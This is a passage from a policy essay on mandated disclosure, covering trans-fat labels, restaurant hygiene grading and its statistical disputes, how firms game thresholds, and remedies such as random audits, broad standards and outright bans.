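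*Trends in Trans Fatty Acids Reformulations of US Supermarket and Brand-Name Foods* (Otite, Jacobson and colleagues, 2013) followed 270 products that had at least 0.5 g of trans fat per serving in 2007. By 2011, 178 of them (66%) had less, and the average for all 270 had fallen from 1.9 to 0.9 g. Of those 178, 146 had dropped below 0.5 g, the level under which a label can give the amount as zero. Half of the 146 still contained partially hydrogenated oil. The researchers tested three such products labelled as having zero trans fat and found an average of 0.3 g per serving.

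Foods labelled "0 g" often still contained some trans fat, but the amounts did fall. All seven doughnut products in the study went from an average of 3.1 g to less than 0.5 g, although every one still used partially hydrogenated oil. Popcorn barely improved, from 4.5 to 3.8 g. The study's average fell by 30% in the first year and 3% in the last. *Prevalence of Partially Hydrogenated Oils in US Packaged Foods, 2012* (Clapp, Curtis and colleagues, 2014) found that 9% of 4,340 top-selling packaged foods still contained the oils in 2012, and that 84% of those declared 0 g of trans fat.

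*Plasma trans-fatty acid concentrations in fasting adults declined* (2017) reports that trans-fat levels in American adults' blood were 54% lower in 2009–10 than in 1999–2000. Restrepo (2020), in *Intake of trans-fats among US youth declined from 1999–2000 to 2009–2010*, calculated a 62% fall for children and teenagers.

The label can't explain the whole decline. Restrepo (2017), in *Blood Levels of Trans Fats Among American Adults Fell*, points out that official dietary advice began to recommend limiting trans fats in 2005. Between 2007 and 2010, the share of Americans living in places that restricted the oils in restaurants rose from about 3% to 20%, and chains such as McDonald's and Burger King phased them out. Two blood surveys a decade apart can't separate these causes. The supermarket study measures the label's effect more directly, but it began a year after the rule took effect and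 had no comparison group. The best evidence that the label itself mattered may be the large number of products whose trans fat content stopped just below 0.5 g, because neither dietary advice nor a general dislike of trans fats would have given firms much reason to choose that amount.

### Restaurant grades

In January 1998 Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grades of A, B or C for restaurants to display in their windows. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose, customers became more sensitive to hygiene, and hospitalisations for food-borne illness fell by about 20%.

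According to the Transparency Policy Project, restaurants with an A gained an estimated 5.7% in revenue after grading began, and those with a C lost 1%. Getting a C instead of an A therefore costs a restaurant nearly 7% of revenue, a large loss in a business with thin profits. The share of restaurants with an A rose from 58% to 83% by 2003.

The hospital finding became very influential. Nearly 30 jurisdictions have since adopted restaurant grading, and Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that officials or commentators cited the finding in 61% of the debates they identified. Ho and his co-authors had assumed the finding was right when they designed a randomised trial of grading in Seattle. They re-examined the finding after noticing that hospital figures were too erratic for their trial to reliably detect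 even a 20% fall.

The original study used data from 1995 to 1999. Ho and colleagues extended the series to 1983–2009 and found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit Southern California, including Los Angeles, and peaked in 1994, so illness was already falling there before anyone posted a grade. When they applied the original method to the rest of Southern California, where no county had changed its grading, they found almost the same apparent effect.

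There was also a flaw in the statistical model. The study was meant to estimate

effect = (F_LA − F_control) − (D_LA − D_control)

where F is the change in food-borne hospitalisations after grading began and D is the change in other digestive illnesses, both on a logarithmic scale. With the rest of Southern California as the control, F was −0.19 in both places, while D was 0.08 in Los Angeles and 0.09 elsewhere, so the effect is about zero. The original model let F and D differ in Los Angeles but gave the control area a single trend for both. With the same data, that produces an effect of −0.28, or a fall of about 24%.

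Jin and Leslie (2019), replying under the same title, maintained that hospitalisations fell in Los Angeles compared with central and Northern California, but accepted that there was no significant difference from the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene across the region. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, find this implausible. Southern California covers 55,000 square miles, and the supposed effect appeared throughout it in the first three months, before inspectors could have visited more than 20,000 restaurants in Los Angeles. They trace the outbreak mainly to one large egg ranch, and producers then began to pasteurise its eggs. The outbreak is the better explanation, so the 20% figure should no longer count as evidence for grading. Ho and colleagues did not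 re-examine the effects on scores and customers.

More recent evidence from New York City is mixed. Firestone and Hedberg (2018), in *Restaurant Inspection Letter Grades and Salmonella Infections, New York, New York, USA*, found that after grading began in 2010, salmonella infections fell by 5.3% a year compared with the rest of the state. Ho (2012), in *Fudging the Nudge*, had found no discernible effect on illness in the first years. The later study covered a longer period, which made a change easier to detect, but comparing one city with one region can't rule out other causes, as the Los Angeles dispute shows.

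Higher grades don't necessarily mean cleaner kitchens. Ho found that 99.9% of graded restaurants in San Diego had an A. An A required 90 points, and 703 restaurants scored exactly 90, while two scored 89. Restaurants could pay for a new inspection, but too few did to explain the pattern. Some owners may have cleaned up just enough to get an A. But inspectors also had discretion over how many points to deduct, and one told a newspaper that giving a B for 89 was "a judgment call".

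In 2017 Los Angeles added a three-point penalty for restaurants with more than one serious violation, apparently to stop scores from clustering at 90. *Making the Violation Fit the Punishment?* (Makofske, 2025) estimates that inspectors became 46% more likely to record a violation as the less serious kind when the new penalty put a grade at risk. The inspectors who did this most were otherwise among the stricter ones, so they may have been sparing restaurants a penalty they thought excessive. In the model, a sympathetic inspector makes E very low.

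### Does mandated disclosure work?

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, American law professors, argue that "mandated disclosure generally fails to achieve its goals". For a disclosure to help, legislators must choose the right facts, firms must present them clearly, and people must notice, understand and use them despite the many other notices they receive. Ben-Shahar and Schneider think this rarely happens. They initially made an exception for short ratings such as restaurant grades, but later doubted the "sensational" fall in illness attributed to those grades.

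In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil compare many disclosure policies and argue that disclosure works when it becomes part of buyers' and sellers' everyday decisions. Buyers must get a simple, relevant fact when they choose, and sellers must notice that buyers are choosing differently and respond. Restaurant grading was one of only two policies they rated "highly effective".

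The dispute is partly about what counts as success. Ben-Shahar and Schneider judge disclosure mainly by whether it helps people make better decisions. By that test, a Proposition 65 warning fails even if it leads a manufacturer to remove lead from a product, because the customer learned nothing. Fung, Graham and Weil would count the cleaner product as a success.

In a 2014 review of the research, George Loewenstein, Cass Sunstein and Russell Golman complained of a "paucity of data supporting the efficacy of such policies", a phrase Ho and colleagues quote. But the three reviewers also concluded that disclosure often has little effect on the people who receive it and a significant effect on those who have to make it. For example, *Is Public Grading Worth the Costs?* (2015) found that grading New York's restaurants improved their compliance with hygiene rules while barely affecting sales. The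 trans-fat labels may have worked the same way, since a company that removes the fat protects customers who never read the label.

Buyers sometimes respond when they see the information while choosing where to buy. When the review site Yelp showed San Francisco restaurants' hygiene scores, intentions to buy from low scorers fell by 12%, according to *Digitizing Disclosure*. A prominent alert for the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that received an alert became less likely to receive another.

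This evidence and the seven cases support the sceptics' view that people rarely use disclosures, and Fung, Graham and Weil's view that firms often react to them. But those reactions are not always improvements. Ho and colleagues cite a study of report cards for heart surgery, which concluded that they left society worse off because of which patients hospitals chose to treat. Leslie himself warned, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005), that American health insurers might change their behaviour "to get the best grade" even if the criteria suited them badly. If firms react mainly to what they fear buyers will do, it matters a great deal whether the cheapest way to ease that fear also removes the hazard.

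### Seven remedies

**Requiring specifics** makes an empty statement harder to write. California now requires its short warnings to name a chemical, and the EU makes large AI developers list the main websites they took text from. Small sellers have to do research to comply, and developers lose trade secrets. This remedy suits over-warning because a business has to learn something about its product before writing the warning, although it can still guess. It would not improve sesame labels, since "contains sesame" is already specific and true.

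**Measuring outcomes** shows the gap between proxy and purpose, as fuel meters did for European cars. It can be slow, intrusive and expensive. Ofcom's study of children's devices was large, but it could compare visits to pornography sites before and after the law for only five children. Measurements also have little effect without penalties, but penalties give manufacturers a reason to influence the readings. Influencing the readings is probably harder than preparing a car for a test, and if so, penalising bad readings is still an improvement.

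A threshold gives firms a definite goal, so they don't have to eliminate every trace. A sesame limit would help bakeries whose cross-contact is already low. But firms aim to land just inside any threshold, as the 0.5 g limit for trans fat and the 90-point cutoff in San Diego both show. Hong Kong, where the limit is 0.3 g per 100 g, has a similar problem. *Trans-fat labelling information on prepackaged foods and beverages sold in Hong Kong* found 200 products that claimed zero trans fat but listed an ingredient that contains it.

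Regulators can reduce the incentive to aim just above a grade cutoff by publishing the underlying score. If customers saw the score, the point between 89 and 90 would matter no more than any other. San Diego's scores were informative even though its grades weren't. Of restaurants that scored below 95 at one inspection, 47% reached 95 at the next, compared with 80% of those that had scored 95 or higher. But a number is harder to take in at the door than a letter, which is why cities chose letters.

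**Auditing at random** raises p for firms that expect nobody to look. None of the seven cases relied on it, and New York's agency did nearly the opposite by reviewing companies that had already published audits. For restaurants, Ho recommends random timing, so that owners can't clean up just for the visit. Audits need staff and a penalty large enough to deter firms. Suppose a New York employer expects publishing a bad audit to cost it $100,000 in legal trouble. With a maximum penalty of $547,500 a year, the employer would need to face at least an 18% chance of being caught and fully penalised for publishing to be cheaper. Audits, however thorough, wouldn't lead to a penalty for a bakery that adds sesame, because adding it is lawful.

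**Forbidding the evasion by name** worked reasonably well in Britain, where the government ruled out self-declared ages for pornography and most of the large sites introduced real checks. It works less well when another evasion is easy to find. When bankers could no longer avoid payroll charges by taking bonuses in shares, they took them in wine, and the Los Angeles inspectors adapted to the 2017 penalty. California took about a decade to list BPS. For sesame, the FDA would have to define a token amount, and bakers could then add slightly more than that, which would be worse for anyone who ate the bread by mistake.

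**Broad standards** avoid this race by stating the result or effort the law expects. Illinois prohibits AI hiring tools that have a discriminatory effect, whatever paperwork the employer has, and Australia requires "reasonable steps" to keep under-16s off social media. Enforcement is slower and less certain under such standards, as Australia has found, and cautious firms may do too much, such as scanning every user's face. Broad standards suit large companies with lawyers, where the regulator has the power to demand internal documents, while small businesses are better off with precise rules.

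A direct ban leaves firms the least room to satisfy the rule without fixing the problem. Denmark virtually eliminated industrial trans fats after banning them in manufactured food in 2004, according to *Systematic review of dietary trans-fat reduction interventions* (Hyseni, Bromley and colleagues, 2017). Danes' average intake had already fallen under earlier measures, from 4.5 g a day in 1976 to 1.5 g in 1995. The review reports reductions of about 0.8 g a day from labelling and about 2.4 g from compulsory reformulation. The second figure appears to come from a study of New York fast food that measured grams per purchase, so the two aren't directly comparable, but reformulation plausibly had the larger effect.

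The United States eventually did the same. According to FDA's *Trans Fat* page, the agency withdrew the oils' presumption of safety in 2015 and barred manufacturers from adding them to most foods after June 2018, with extra time for existing stock until 2021. By then, companies had shown under the labeling rule that they could make most kinds of food without the oils, which probably made the ban easier to impose. A ban can still lead to substitution, and it takes the product away from everyone. That was acceptable for an oil nobody needed and that had good replacements, but a ban on sesame would be much harder to justify.
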